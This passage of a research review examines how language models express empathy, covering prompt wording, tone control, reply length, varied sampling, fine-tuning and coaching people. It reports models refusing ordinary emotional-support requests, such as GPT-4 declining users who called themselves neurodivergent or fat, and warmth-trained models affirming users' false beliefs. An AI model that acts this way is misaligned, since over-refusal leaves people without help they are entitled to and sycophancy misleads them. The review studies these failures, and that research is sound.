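Because replies vary at random, the gap will be above zero even for a model whose empathy doesn't depend on the wording. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8, chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.19 with five wordings and 100 replies each, and a gap above 0.31 only about one time in twenty. Model B's gap is therefore about what chance would produce, while model A's is far larger. With only ten replies per wording, the chance gap averages 0.59 and exceeds 0.98 one time in twenty, so even model A's gap would be weak evidence that wording matters. The gap also tends to grow with the number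 of wordings, so comparisons between models are fair only if the models were tested on the same set.

### What a request for empathy adds

Adding instructions to the prompt can make a large difference to empathy. In *Unlikely Storyteller*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 written consultations from 2016 to 2020 from a Chinese health website. They had o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025, answer each patient's question twice, first with no special instructions and then with a short paragraph asking for storytelling, empathy, personal tailoring and clear explanations. A language model labelled these replies and the physicians' original ones, and an expert in health communication checked and corrected the labels.

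| What the replies contained | Physicians | Model without the prompt | Model with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive statements per reply | 0.09 | 0.43 | 1.99 |
| Metaphors, analogies and short stories per reply | 0.03 | 0.01 | 3.67 |
| Replies linking the patient's emotion to their situation | 2.6% | 14.4% | 99.1% |
| Replies that considered the patient's preferences | 15.0% | 20.6% | 54.2% |

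The unprompted model offered more explicit support than the physicians because it offered support in more of its replies. It offered none in 68.8% of replies, compared with 93.2% for the physicians. Both averaged about 1.4 supportive statements in the replies that offered any.

Without the prompt, the model often put its sympathy in a formulaic opening or closing line. A patient worried about a scan might get a kind greeting, several paragraphs of information and a kind farewell, with nothing in between about the worry. With the prompt, many replies mixed support with the explanation and advice, and nearly all replies explained why the patient's feeling made sense. Explaining this with a stock line is harder, because the reply has to mention something about the case.

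The prompt asked for four things at once, so the results don't show how much of the change a request for empathy alone would have produced. Reply length also differed substantially between the three groups, and the counts in the table are per reply, not per word. But Wang and colleagues adjusted for length in their statistical models and say length doesn't explain the prompt's effect. No patients rated the replies, so it is unknown whether patients would have felt better understood.

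The prompt that raised the model's expressed empathy also made its replies more formulaic. The physicians rarely used vivid comparisons, and when they did, it was often after several follow-up questions or when the patient was especially anxious. The prompted model used several in a typical reply, whether or not the patient seemed to need them. Wang and colleagues warn that validation repeated with little variation can become a "reassurance stamp" and lose credibility over time.

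### Asking for a particular tone

Recent models can also adjust their tone by degrees. In *Emotional and Literacy Adaptation in Large Language Model–Based Medical Guidance*, Casino, Martínez-Ballesté and Batista (2026) defined five levels of emotional sensitivity, from blunt and factual (0) to highly reassuring (4), and three levels of literacy. They tested Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT 5.2 and Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model that can run on a local computer. Each model received the profile of the same older patient, who asked what medical advice to follow for a better quality of life. It answered 45 times, once for every combination of emotional level, literacy level and three versions of the instructions.

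Two of the researchers rated the 180 replies. Their published averages imply that 144 replies had the requested emotional level and the other 36 missed it by one level. The models matched the requested literacy level more often, missing it in only six replies.

Moderate tones were harder for the models to produce than extreme ones. The models missed the neutral level in 12 of 36 replies and the bluntest in only 2. A developer who wants a chatbot to be kind without gushing may therefore need to test its tone more carefully than one who wants it to be blunt. But Casino and colleagues used only one patient and one fairly calm question, and someone in a crisis might be harder to answer.

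The models were worse at recognising a tone than at producing it. When they rated their own replies, their estimates of the emotional level were off by 0.5 to 1.1 levels on average, depending on the model and the prompt. For the bluntest replies, the average error was 1.6 levels, because the models placed them too close to the middle of the scale. A developer therefore can't rely on a model to check its own tone.

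### When a request changes something else

A prompt that asks for one element of empathy can weaken another. In *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models from 2023 and 2024 on 200 posts from people seeking support. Software scored each reply from 0 to 2 for emotional reactions, interpretations and explorations, the three labels described in the first section. None of the researchers' prompts changed only one score. One prompt strongly increased explorations, which are mostly questions, but did not increase interpretations and made two of the models write shorter replies.

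Ha and colleagues also gave the models roles. When they told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct "You are an empathetic person" instead of "You are a person", its score for emotional reactions rose by 0.18, while its scores for interpretations and explorations fell by 0.25 and 0.11. On this measure, the model became warmer but showed less understanding. "You are a psychotherapist", which a developer might also use to get a caring chatbot, lowered interpretations by about the same amount but slightly lowered emotional reactions instead of raising them.

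Clumsy prompts aren't the only cause of the side effects, which also appeared when Ha and colleagues changed the models' internal activity directly to produce more questions. The question score rose in all three models, but the scores for emotional reactions and interpretations fell. The researchers suggest that questions may take up space in a reply that an acknowledgment would otherwise fill. These are automatic scores for models with seven or eight billion parameters, and nobody has checked whether readers would notice the differences.

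*The Illusion of Empathy?* (Cuadra, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a more worrying side effect in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, tested in 2023. In one message, a self-described Nazi wrote that nothing seemed to have any point. Without special instructions, GPT-3.5 responded kindly to the despair and condemned Nazi beliefs. When the researchers told it to be an empathetic chatbot, it offered sympathy but left out the condemnation. A developer who asked only for more empathy might not expect the model to stop objecting to a hateful ideology, though people may disagree about whether someone offering support should condemn a person's views at such a moment.

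The same request for empathy made almost no difference to the replies' scores. Cuadra and colleagues had each model write about 65 replies to each of three Reddit posts, with and without the request, and scored them with software based on the same three labels. The average totals ranged from 1.88 to 2.15 out of 6, and the request never changed an average by more than 0.17.

The scores moved so little partly because the software gave top marks for emotional reactions to every model reply that contained "I'm sorry", and 89% of the replies did. When GPT-4 was asked for empathy, 51 of its 65 replies to one post were the same refusal, in which it said it was really sorry but was "unable to provide the help that you need". Another ten were nearly identical. The refusals scored higher for emotional reactions than the four replies that suggested practical steps. With a score like this, the paraphrase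 gap could be close to zero even if rewording an instruction turned help into refusal. A good test would therefore also count refusals and record what kind of support each reply gave.

### The case of Med-PaLM 2

Med-PaLM 2, the Google model that used less empathic language than dermatologists, had no instruction to be empathic. Li, Wang and colleagues suggest in *Conversational AI in health* (2024) that this may explain the result. Their prompt told the model to pretend to be a doctor, to ask clarifying questions before suggesting a diagnosis, to ask whether the user had more questions, and to avoid bias. It did not mention feelings or tone.

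The experiment can't show whether leaving out a request for empathy mattered, because the researchers never tested the model with one. Eighteen people with skin problems believed they were chatting with an AI, but ten were talking to a dermatologist and only eight to Med-PaLM 2. A dermatologist could also edit the model's messages before they were sent, which makes the comparison less clear because some of the wording may have come from a doctor.

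The review by Howcroft and colleagues treats the difference in empathy as significant across expressions of appreciation, acknowledgment and compassion, but Li and colleagues report a significant difference only for appreciation. They counted messages of each kind per conversation, and the dermatologists sent significantly more messages overall, which gave them more chances to express appreciation. Med-PaLM 2 was also built to answer single questions and received only the previous 300 words of the conversation, which could have limited its replies whatever the prompt asked for.

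Doctors also did better than a much newer system. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) describes 120 telehealth encounters, 30 in each of four groups. Primary care physicians did at least as well as an "AI co-clinician" on every general measure of quality, and perceived empathy had one of the largest gaps. In live conversation, empathy also depends on tone of voice and timing, so a prompt that improves written replies may not be enough.

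### Longer replies look more empathic

Asking a model to be brief can change whether its answers are rated as more empathetic than people's. In *Comparing Provider and ChatGPT Responses to Breast Reconstruction Patient Questions*, Soroudi, Gozali and colleagues (2024) took ten questions from patients' messages and collected answers from clinicians and two versions of ChatGPT. Each version answered once at its usual length and once with an instruction to be brief. Two medical students rated the empathy of the answers from 1 to 5. ChatGPT's full answers scored significantly higher than the clinicians', but its brief ones did not (p = 0.125).

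The brief answers may still have been somewhat more empathic than the clinicians', because a study with ten questions can easily miss a moderate difference. Howcroft and colleagues estimate GPT-4's advantage in this study at 0.83 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 1.75, so the true advantage could be anything from none to very large. Still, van Duijn and colleagues also warn that people tend to rate longer replies as more empathic, whatever they contain.

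If researchers let each writer choose the length of a reply, their results mix what the writer chose to say with how long the reply was. Suppose a chatbot writes 400 words with two supportive statements, and a doctor writes 100 words with one. The chatbot's reply has twice as many supportive statements as the doctor's, but half as many per 100 words.

Researchers can leave the length of replies free if they want to know which reply patients would prefer in practice, since patients may find a long reply comforting because it suggests that someone took trouble over it. If they want to know whether a model is better at choosing what to say, they need to give people and models the same limit and check that both keep to it. The pooled advantage of 0.87 over health workers probably reflects both the content of the chatbots' replies and their length.

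Length can't explain the whole advantage. In the study that identified the common template, GPT-4 Turbo's replies and the hired freelancers' replies both averaged 234 words, but GPT-4 Turbo's scored about half a point higher for empathy. In the HEART tests, people and models both wrote one to three sentences, and the leading models of 2025 still did better than people on ordinary conversations. Brief replies from current models may therefore compare better with people's than the brief replies that Soroudi and colleagues collected.

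A request for empathy may also raise ratings by making replies longer. Casino and colleagues found that models generally wrote longer replies when told to show more emotional sensitivity. To separate the effect of length from that of empathy, researchers could test prompts with and without a request for empathy, and add the same word limit to both.

### The person's own words

The person seeking support also writes part of the prompt, usually without considering how a model will react to particular words. Some differences in the replies are appropriate, since a 16-year-old and an 80-year-old who have both lost a parent may need different advice. Withholding help because of an irrelevant detail is harder to defend.

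Cuadra and colleagues cite an example that predates today's chatbots, Microsoft's Zo. When someone told Zo that they sometimes got bullied, it replied, "ugh, i hate that that's happening to you", and asked what had happened. When someone said they got bullied for being Muslim, it replied that it had no interest in chatting about religion. Microsoft had designed Zo to avoid controversial subjects, and the word "Muslim" was enough to make it refuse to talk instead of sympathizing.

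The researchers found something similar in early language models. In five attempts, Google's Bard declined to help someone who wrote "I was raped", although it offered resources to people who said they were depressed or being abused. The researchers suggest that training meant to keep models away from forbidden topics can also stop them from helping with related ones.

They then tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 65 identities across areas such as race, religion, disability, wealth and body size. In one message, a person with health problems stated an identity, worried about how others would treat them, and asked for advice. When the person was "neurotypical", GPT-4 wrote 222 words, including six practical steps. When the person was "neurodivergent", "depressed" or "fat", it apologised, said it couldn't help, and recommended talking to a professional or a trusted person. GPT-3.5 rarely refused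 in this way.

These refusals don't prove that GPT-4 treated the identities differently. The researchers ran each message only once with a request for empathy and once without, so they can't separate the effect of the identity from random variation. GPT-4 also gave the same refusal in most of its replies to the Reddit post described above, when the writer stated none of the 65 identities. To show discrimination, they would have had to send each message many times and compare how often GPT-4 refused for each identity. Both models are now several generations old, so the refusals are mainly of historical interest.

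Later research suggests that personal details still affect the replies. *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?* (2025) describes simulated conversations in which users of different ages, genders and cultures told models about the same emotional experience. In one example, the reply to a woman from a Confucian culture drew more on her culture, while the reply to a man from an English-speaking culture focused on solving the problem. Either reply might suit the person, but the model could also be relying on a stereotype about what men and women want.

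A model's reply may depend as much on how people reveal their identity as on the identity itself. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares different cues to the same identity, such as names and dialect. Replies differed more between cues for the same group than between groups signalled by the same cue. That research did not focus on empathy, but it casts doubt on any test that relies on one kind of cue. People seldom begin a request for support with "I am a neurodivergent person", so the replies they get could differ from those that Cuadra and colleagues collected.

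There is little evidence on whether models are more empathic in some languages than in others. Howcroft and colleagues include a 2024 study by Xu and colleagues, which compared GPT-4's answers about lupus with those of rheumatologists, in Chinese and English. The table shows GPT-4's lead on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Raters | Chinese answers | English answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rheumatologists | 0.48 | 0.13 (not significant) |
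| People with lupus | 0.18 (not significant) | 1.32 |

GPT-4's advantage was larger in Chinese in the rheumatologists' ratings, but the patients' ratings suggest it was smaller. The advantage also depends on how empathic the human answers were in each language, so neither result shows that GPT-4 itself was warmer in one language than the other.

No published experiment seems to have tested, either, whether models respond differently when people describe an event without saying how they feel about it. For example, one bereaved person might write, "I'm devastated that I missed my dad's last call," while another might write only, "He rang that afternoon and I didn't pick up." ChatGPT did respond more warmly to young cancer patients' questions that mentioned worry than to one about hormones, but those questions also differed in subject. A proper test would change only whether the person names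 the feeling. This matters because people who find it hardest to talk about their feelings may get the least comfort.

### Tests that reword one instruction

The second kind of sensitivity is poorly measured. No published experiment on models from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured how much replies change when the same request for empathy is reworded. Comparing the successive prompts for the 2023 psychiatrist chatbot doesn't isolate the effect of wording, because each prompt added new instructions.

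Casino and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of wording, with three versions of their instructions. All three asked for the same emotional levels, but the middle and long versions described them in more detail. The table shows how many of the 15 replies under each version missed the requested level, calculated from the published averages.

| Model | Short | Middle | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
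| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| GPT 5.2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 7 | 1 | 2 |

For the three large commercial models, the best and worst versions of the prompt differed by one reply out of 15, so there is no sign that the version mattered. Casino and colleagues write that Claude and GPT did best with the short version, but their figures slightly favour the middle one. Gemma seems to have done worse with the short version, with seven misses against one for the middle version. If the two versions were equally good, a difference that large would occur by chance in only about one comparison in 30. But three versions and four models allow twelve such comparisons, so one large difference is weak evidence.

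These results are mildly reassuring about large models, but fifteen replies per version are too few to rule out moderate sensitivity, and each model wrote only one reply for each combination of settings. The longer versions add detail, so Gemma's improvement may be a sensible response to clearer instructions. All three versions also defined each emotional level in words, which may leave less to interpretation than a bare "Reply with empathy".

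A direct test would not be difficult. Testing five paraphrases of the instruction on 100 messages from people in distress would give 500 replies per model, enough to detect a gap like model A's in the constructed example. The main cost would be paying people to rate the replies, which would be hard to avoid because models misjudge even their own tone. Researchers should also give the same five instructions to human writers. If the human replies were also rated lower under "Your reply should be empathic", the wording would be the likely cause, and the model's lower score would not be a sign of brittleness.

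## What makes the replies less formulaic, and at what cost?

Developers can make replies less formulaic by changing the prompt, the way software chooses a reply, or the model itself. Each approach has made text more varied or raised empathy scores in at least one test. But researchers rarely measured both variety and empathy, and they seldom asked the people the replies were meant to comfort what they thought. Making a model warmer also makes it less accurate.

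### Reasoning about the person first

A developer can tell a model to think about the person's feelings before it answers. *Chain of Empathy* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tried this with text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model. The prompts told the model to find a word that showed the person's emotion and then work out what in the person or the situation had led to it. Each of the four versions followed a different kind of therapy. The one based on cognitive behavioural therapy, for example, told the model to look for negative patterns of thought.

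For each of 1,480 Reddit posts, the model wrote a reply and chose the most suitable strategy: emotional reaction, interpretation or exploration. Without the reasoning steps, it chose exploration for about 87% of posts and interpretation for almost none, judging from the published error rates. With the cognitive behavioural version of the steps, it chose exploration for about 58% and interpretation for about 30%.

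With the reasoning steps, the model used a wider range of strategies but did not choose them better. Its choice matched the strategy of the human reply in 34.0% of cases without the steps and in 31.9–33.6% with them, while guessing would match in about 33%. The human replies are also a doubtful standard. When one person wrote about a violent fight between their parents, the human reply was "Everything is wrong with people." The model's reply was kinder, but it began "I'm so sorry you had to witness that" and called the person's feelings understandable. Lee and colleagues did not count such stock phrases or ask anyone how empathic the replies seemed.

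Later work suggests that the kind of reasoning matters. *Investigating the Effects of Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought on Empathetic Dialogue Generation* reports that "Let's think step by step" did not improve empathic replies enough. A prompt to take the other person's perspective worked better and improved emotion accuracy by 21%. In *Empathy-R1* (2025), the model writes out a four-step analysis separately from its answer: the person's emotion and context, the causes and beliefs behind the emotion, what the person wants, and a strategy for the reply.

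Reasoning may add little to a model that already replies well. *The Thinking Therapist* (2025) compared three versions of a model that delivered a form of talking therapy. Reasoning raised the empathy score of the weakest version, which had learned by imitating examples, from 4.72 to about 5.07. It made no significant difference to the original model or to the version trained on preferences.

### Adding labels and examples to the prompt

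A developer can also add a separate emotion classifier, as Belkhir and Sadat did in 2023, and pass the emotion it detects to the model. But this doesn't ensure that the reply will be comforting. Even if the classifier correctly labels the message about the missed call as guilt, the model could still answer "I understand your feelings."

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Multistage Fine-Tuning and Empathy Alignment Approach*, give a better idea of what an emotion label contributes. (They are a different team from the one behind *Unlikely Storyteller*.) Their method, E-URIAL, leaves the model unchanged and builds a longer prompt:

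1. A model labels the person's emotion, both in the latest message and over the whole conversation.
2. Another model predicts whether the person needs exploration, comfort or action, and whether the reply should clarify, support or challenge.
3. Software searches a collection of real counselling sessions for the exchanges closest in meaning to the current one.
4. The model receives the labels, these examples and the conversation, and writes its reply.

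Master's students in clinical and counselling psychology rated the replies. With three examples, GPT-4's empathy score rose from 0.76 to 0.86 and its helpfulness score from 0.55 to 0.75. Ten examples did no better than three. The team then removed parts of the prompt for its own model, YuanChat-Huozi3.5.

| Prompt | Empathy score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.86 |
| Full E-URIAL prompt | 0.89 |
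| Without emotion labels | 0.86 |
| Without strategy labels | 0.80 |
| With fixed, generic examples | 0.73 |

The emotion labels added only 0.03. Strategy labels mattered more, and without them the model often fell back on "I'm sorry to hear that". Fixed examples scored well below the ordinary prompt, so badly matched examples may be worse than none.

In one conversation, a person mentioned a huge fight with someone. With fixed examples, the model's reply described fighting as unpleasant and suggested communicating well. With matched examples, its reply described the fight as sad and infuriating, and then included the question, "what point did you most want him to understand?" But matching also led to some replies to students that used workplace terms from the retrieved examples.

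These scores measure how empathetic the replies seemed to observers. The team did not count how often phrases recurred across replies, so its evidence on stock phrases comes from reading the replies. The scores also don't measure missed instructions, which Chen and colleagues addressed by adding hidden reminders to the prompt.

### Asking for several replies and drawing one

Zhang and colleagues developed verbalized sampling to recover some of the variety that preference training removes. The prompt asks for several possible replies, each with a probability, and software draws one of them. In this constructed example, a model has received the message about the missed call:

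| Candidate reply | Stated probability |
|---|---|
| "I'm so sorry about your dad." | 0.45 |
| "You couldn't have known what that call was." | 0.25 |
| "What would you have wanted to tell him?" | 0.15 |
| "I imagine you keep looking at that missed call." | 0.10 |
| "What was he like on the phone?" | 0.05 |

If the software follows the stated probabilities, it will use the first line in about 45 of 100 such conversations. For more variety, a developer can ask only for candidates with a probability below 0.10.

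Zhang and colleagues argue that a model asked for one reply gives the most typical one, whereas the most typical answer to a request for several replies with their probabilities is a varied set. They tested this second kind of prompt, called verbalized sampling, on poems written by a 70-billion-parameter Tulu model. The poems' variety score was 45.4% before the later stages of training. After preference training, it was 10.8% with an ordinary prompt and about 30% with verbalized sampling.

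Their test closest to emotional support used 200 conversations in which one person urges another to donate to a children's charity. Models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, played the person deciding whether to give. The table shows averages across the models. Higher numbers mean more variety.

| Method | Variety of words (Distinct-1) | Variety of meaning |
|---|---|---|
| One reply requested | 0.178 | 0.577 |
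| List of replies requested | 0.234 | 0.641 |
| Replies with probabilities requested | 0.269 | 0.664 |
| People | 0.419 | 0.721 |

Asking for a plain list gave about three-fifths of the gain in word variety and three-quarters of the gain in variety of meaning, so asking for probabilities may matter less than asking for several replies. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as asking for all the answers at once, or worse. On simple questions with many right answers, 100 answers from GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possibilities with the plain request and 87.2% when the same prompt also asked for probabilities.

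Verbalized sampling lowered quality for some models. When GPT-4.1 wrote stories, the method raised its variety score from 19.0 to 29.2 but lowered its quality score, given by another model, from 59.7 to 54.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained about as much variety with no loss of quality. Spreading the request over several turns brought GPT-4.1's quality score to 58.9, almost what it was without verbalized sampling.

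None of the main experiments involved comforting anyone, so they show that the text is more varied but not that it comforts people better. The replies may also still follow the same template, because all five candidates could validate the person and then give advice. Software could label the tactics in each candidate and discard candidates that repeat the previous reply's pattern, but the developer would have to check that the rest suited the person.

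### Training on counselling sessions

Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on chosen examples. Wang and colleagues took their examples from a Chinese counselling service's sessions in 2022 and 2023, with identifying details removed. Two models labelled each counsellor's reply by stage and technique, and the team kept the 104,897 replies on which the two models' labels matched. GLM-4, a Chinese language model, rewrote each reply to fit its labels more closely. The team then trained two models, Huozi3.5 and GLM-4-9B-Chat, on the rewritten replies.

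Eight clinical professionals rated the replies to 70 real counselling situations from 0 to 2, without knowing who had written each one.

| Writer | Empathic attunement | Helpfulness | Safety and boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huozi3.5 | 0.33 | 1.23 | 1.45 |
| Huozi3.5 after training | 1.28 | 1.26 | 1.69 |
| GLM-4-9B-Chat | 0.97 | 0.85 | 1.43 |
| GLM-4-9B-Chat after training | 1.03 | 1.17 | 1.60 |
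| CharacterGLM | 1.52 | 1.36 | 1.72 |
| Counsellors | 1.13 | 1.22 | 1.69 |

Training greatly improved Huozi3.5's attunement but barely changed GLM-4-9B-Chat's. Huozi3.5's gain depends on a very low starting score, and the psychology students disagreed with the professionals about that score, rating the untrained Huozi3.5 as more empathic than the untrained GLM-4-9B-Chat. CharacterGLM, a model built to play characters, had the highest score in every column without this training. The comparison leaves out current commercial models.

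Rewriting the replies may have brought back some of the habits the team wanted to remove, because a language model wrote the final version of every training example. When two experts checked 216 of the rewritten replies, they judged 95% of them realistic for a counselling setting but only 59% appropriately empathic.

*The Thinking Therapist* also provides evidence against imitation training. Its imitation-trained models scored lower for empathy than the original model. The models trained on preferences scored highest, at up to 5.76, so preference training can raise empathy scores even though it can also make stock lines more common. Neither study measured variety across replies or asked people who needed support what they thought of them.

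### Rewarding good conversations

In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds more likely. *Empathy-R1* combines this with its four steps of reasoning. The result depends heavily on what the scoring system rewards. If it scores each reply separately, using the same opening sentence in every reply doesn't lower the score.

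One way round this is to have another model play the distressed user for several turns and to base the reward on how the whole conversation went. Repetition can then lower the score, but only if the simulated user responds badly to it, and a model that was itself trained to favour stock phrases might not.

Developers can also reward varied tactics directly. Suppose the reward is a reply's empathy score minus 0.4 times the share of its tactics that the previous reply also used. The previous reply used validation and advice. A new reply that uses both again and scores 0.8 for empathy gets a reward of 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. One that uses validation and a question scores only 0.7 for empathy but gets 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5, because only half its tactics are repeated, so training favours it.

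This reward would discourage the template, but it would also penalise a model for validating someone a second time when they need it. A model could also get a higher reward by changing tactics at random. Rewarding tactics that suit the moment is safer, and Zhao, Sui and colleagues did something similar when they trained on preferences between strategies.

### What extra warmth costs

Developers who want less mechanical replies may train a model to be warmer. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested the side effects of doing this. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations with more empathy, validation and informal language, without changing the content. They then trained five models on the results: GPT-4o, Mistral Small, Qwen2.5-32B and two sizes of Llama 3.1.

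The original and warm models answered questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. In some versions of the questions, the user also expressed a feeling or suggested a wrong answer, such as London for the capital of France.

| Question | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 7.4 |
| With an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
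| With a false belief | 11.0 |
| With a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, depending on the task, so an average increase of 7.4 points is large. The paper's abstract gives much higher increases, of 10 to 30 points. The warm models were also about 40% more likely to affirm a false belief. An Oxford Internet Institute (2026) web page with the same title as the paper gives the example of a myth that coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models reject the myth, but a warm one called coughing an "interesting response" to a heart attack.

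Training of any kind can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same replies. Those models made about as many errors as the originals, or fewer. The warm models gave shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. The warm models did about as well as the originals on most standard tests and refused harmful requests about as often, so a developer who ran only those checks could miss the extra errors.

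A system prompt that asked for warmth had a smaller and less consistent effect. Even so, when the user stated a false belief, errors rose by up to 14 points for Qwen and 12 for the larger Llama, so developers can't assume that prompting for warmth avoids the added errors.

The rewriting added validation and expressions of empathy, which stock lines already supply in quantity. The experiment did not test variety, so a method that changes the wording or order of tactics without adding warmth might avoid this problem. The false beliefs were also mostly about facts, so the experiment doesn't show whether a warm model would go along with a grieving person's belief that a death was their fault, though Ibrahim and colleagues found early signs of too much agreement in personal advice. They suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of kind but honest disagreement.

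### Variety and people at risk

More varied replies could include more unsuitable ones, and an average score can hide this. To take invented figures, suppose a model's usual reply is unsuitable for a person at risk once in 500 times, and its less common replies once in 50. If each reply fails independently, the chance of at least one unsuitable reply in 30 is about 6% when the model always gives the usual kind and 45% when it always gives the less common kind. In practice, a standard reply that is unsuitable for someone may be unsuitable every time, and variety would then give that person a better chance of getting a suitable one.

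The published tests do not establish whether making replies less formulaic also makes them less safe. Zhang and colleagues report that verbalized sampling did not reduce safety, but their main experiments did not include people in distress. In Wang and colleagues' tests, training raised the safety scores of both models, but each model gave only 70 replies. Even if none of those had been dangerous, the true rate of dangerous replies could plausibly have been as high as 4%. A useful test would include many messages from people at risk, sample many replies to each, and report the worst replies as well as the average.

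Until someone runs such a test, developers could vary ordinary replies but keep fixed wording for crisis resources, which many people with mental health problems say they want. This approach depends on the software recognising a crisis, even when the person only hints at it.

### Coaching people instead

A language model can also teach people to comfort each other. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) had 968 people in the United States chat with a model that played someone in trouble, such as someone who had lost a job or a relative. Each participant had three four-minute conversations. Between conversations, some participants received feedback from an AI coach, some watched two videos totaling about a minute and a half, some did both, and some did neither.

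The coach most often suggested validating feelings, holding back advice and encouraging the other person to say more. Another model scored the conversations for these and similar behaviours.

| Training | Gain in expressed empathy, in standard deviations | People who clearly improved |
|---|---|---|
| None | Baseline | 2.9% |
| Videos | 0.55 | 9.0% |
| AI coach | 0.98 | 21.6% |
| Both | 1.26 | 26.3% |

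The average gain from the coach is large, but most people's scores changed no more than measurement error could explain. The videos reduced unwanted advice as much as the coach did. Kumar and colleagues also asked 150 people to choose the more empathic of two conversations. They conclude that an observer would prefer a coached conversation about two-thirds of the time, but their fitted curve implies about 58% for a gain of that size.

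Coaching did not make people write like chatbots. The template that Gueorguieva and colleagues found in most model replies appeared in 13.0% of coached participants' first conversations and 12.6% of their last. Only 1.3% of conversations after coaching contained a full phrase that the coach had recommended, although about a quarter reused at least three words in a row. People who had both the coach and the videos wrote slightly more alike by the third conversation.

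Kumar and colleagues also had four models play the supporter, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8. They scored how much each message differed from the most similar message by another supporter responding to the same problem. The models averaged 0.18 to 0.20, while a random sample of people averaged 0.44, so fairly recent models still repeat themselves far more than people do. The human conversations ranked in the top tenth for empathy scored 0.35 to 0.38, which suggests that good human support is somewhat more uniform than average human support, but much less uniform than a model's.

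A model played everyone in need of comfort, so the experiment can't show whether a real person would have felt better. It also tested people only minutes after the coaching, and the skill may not last. Coaching people to comfort others doesn't help someone who has nobody but a chatbot to tell.
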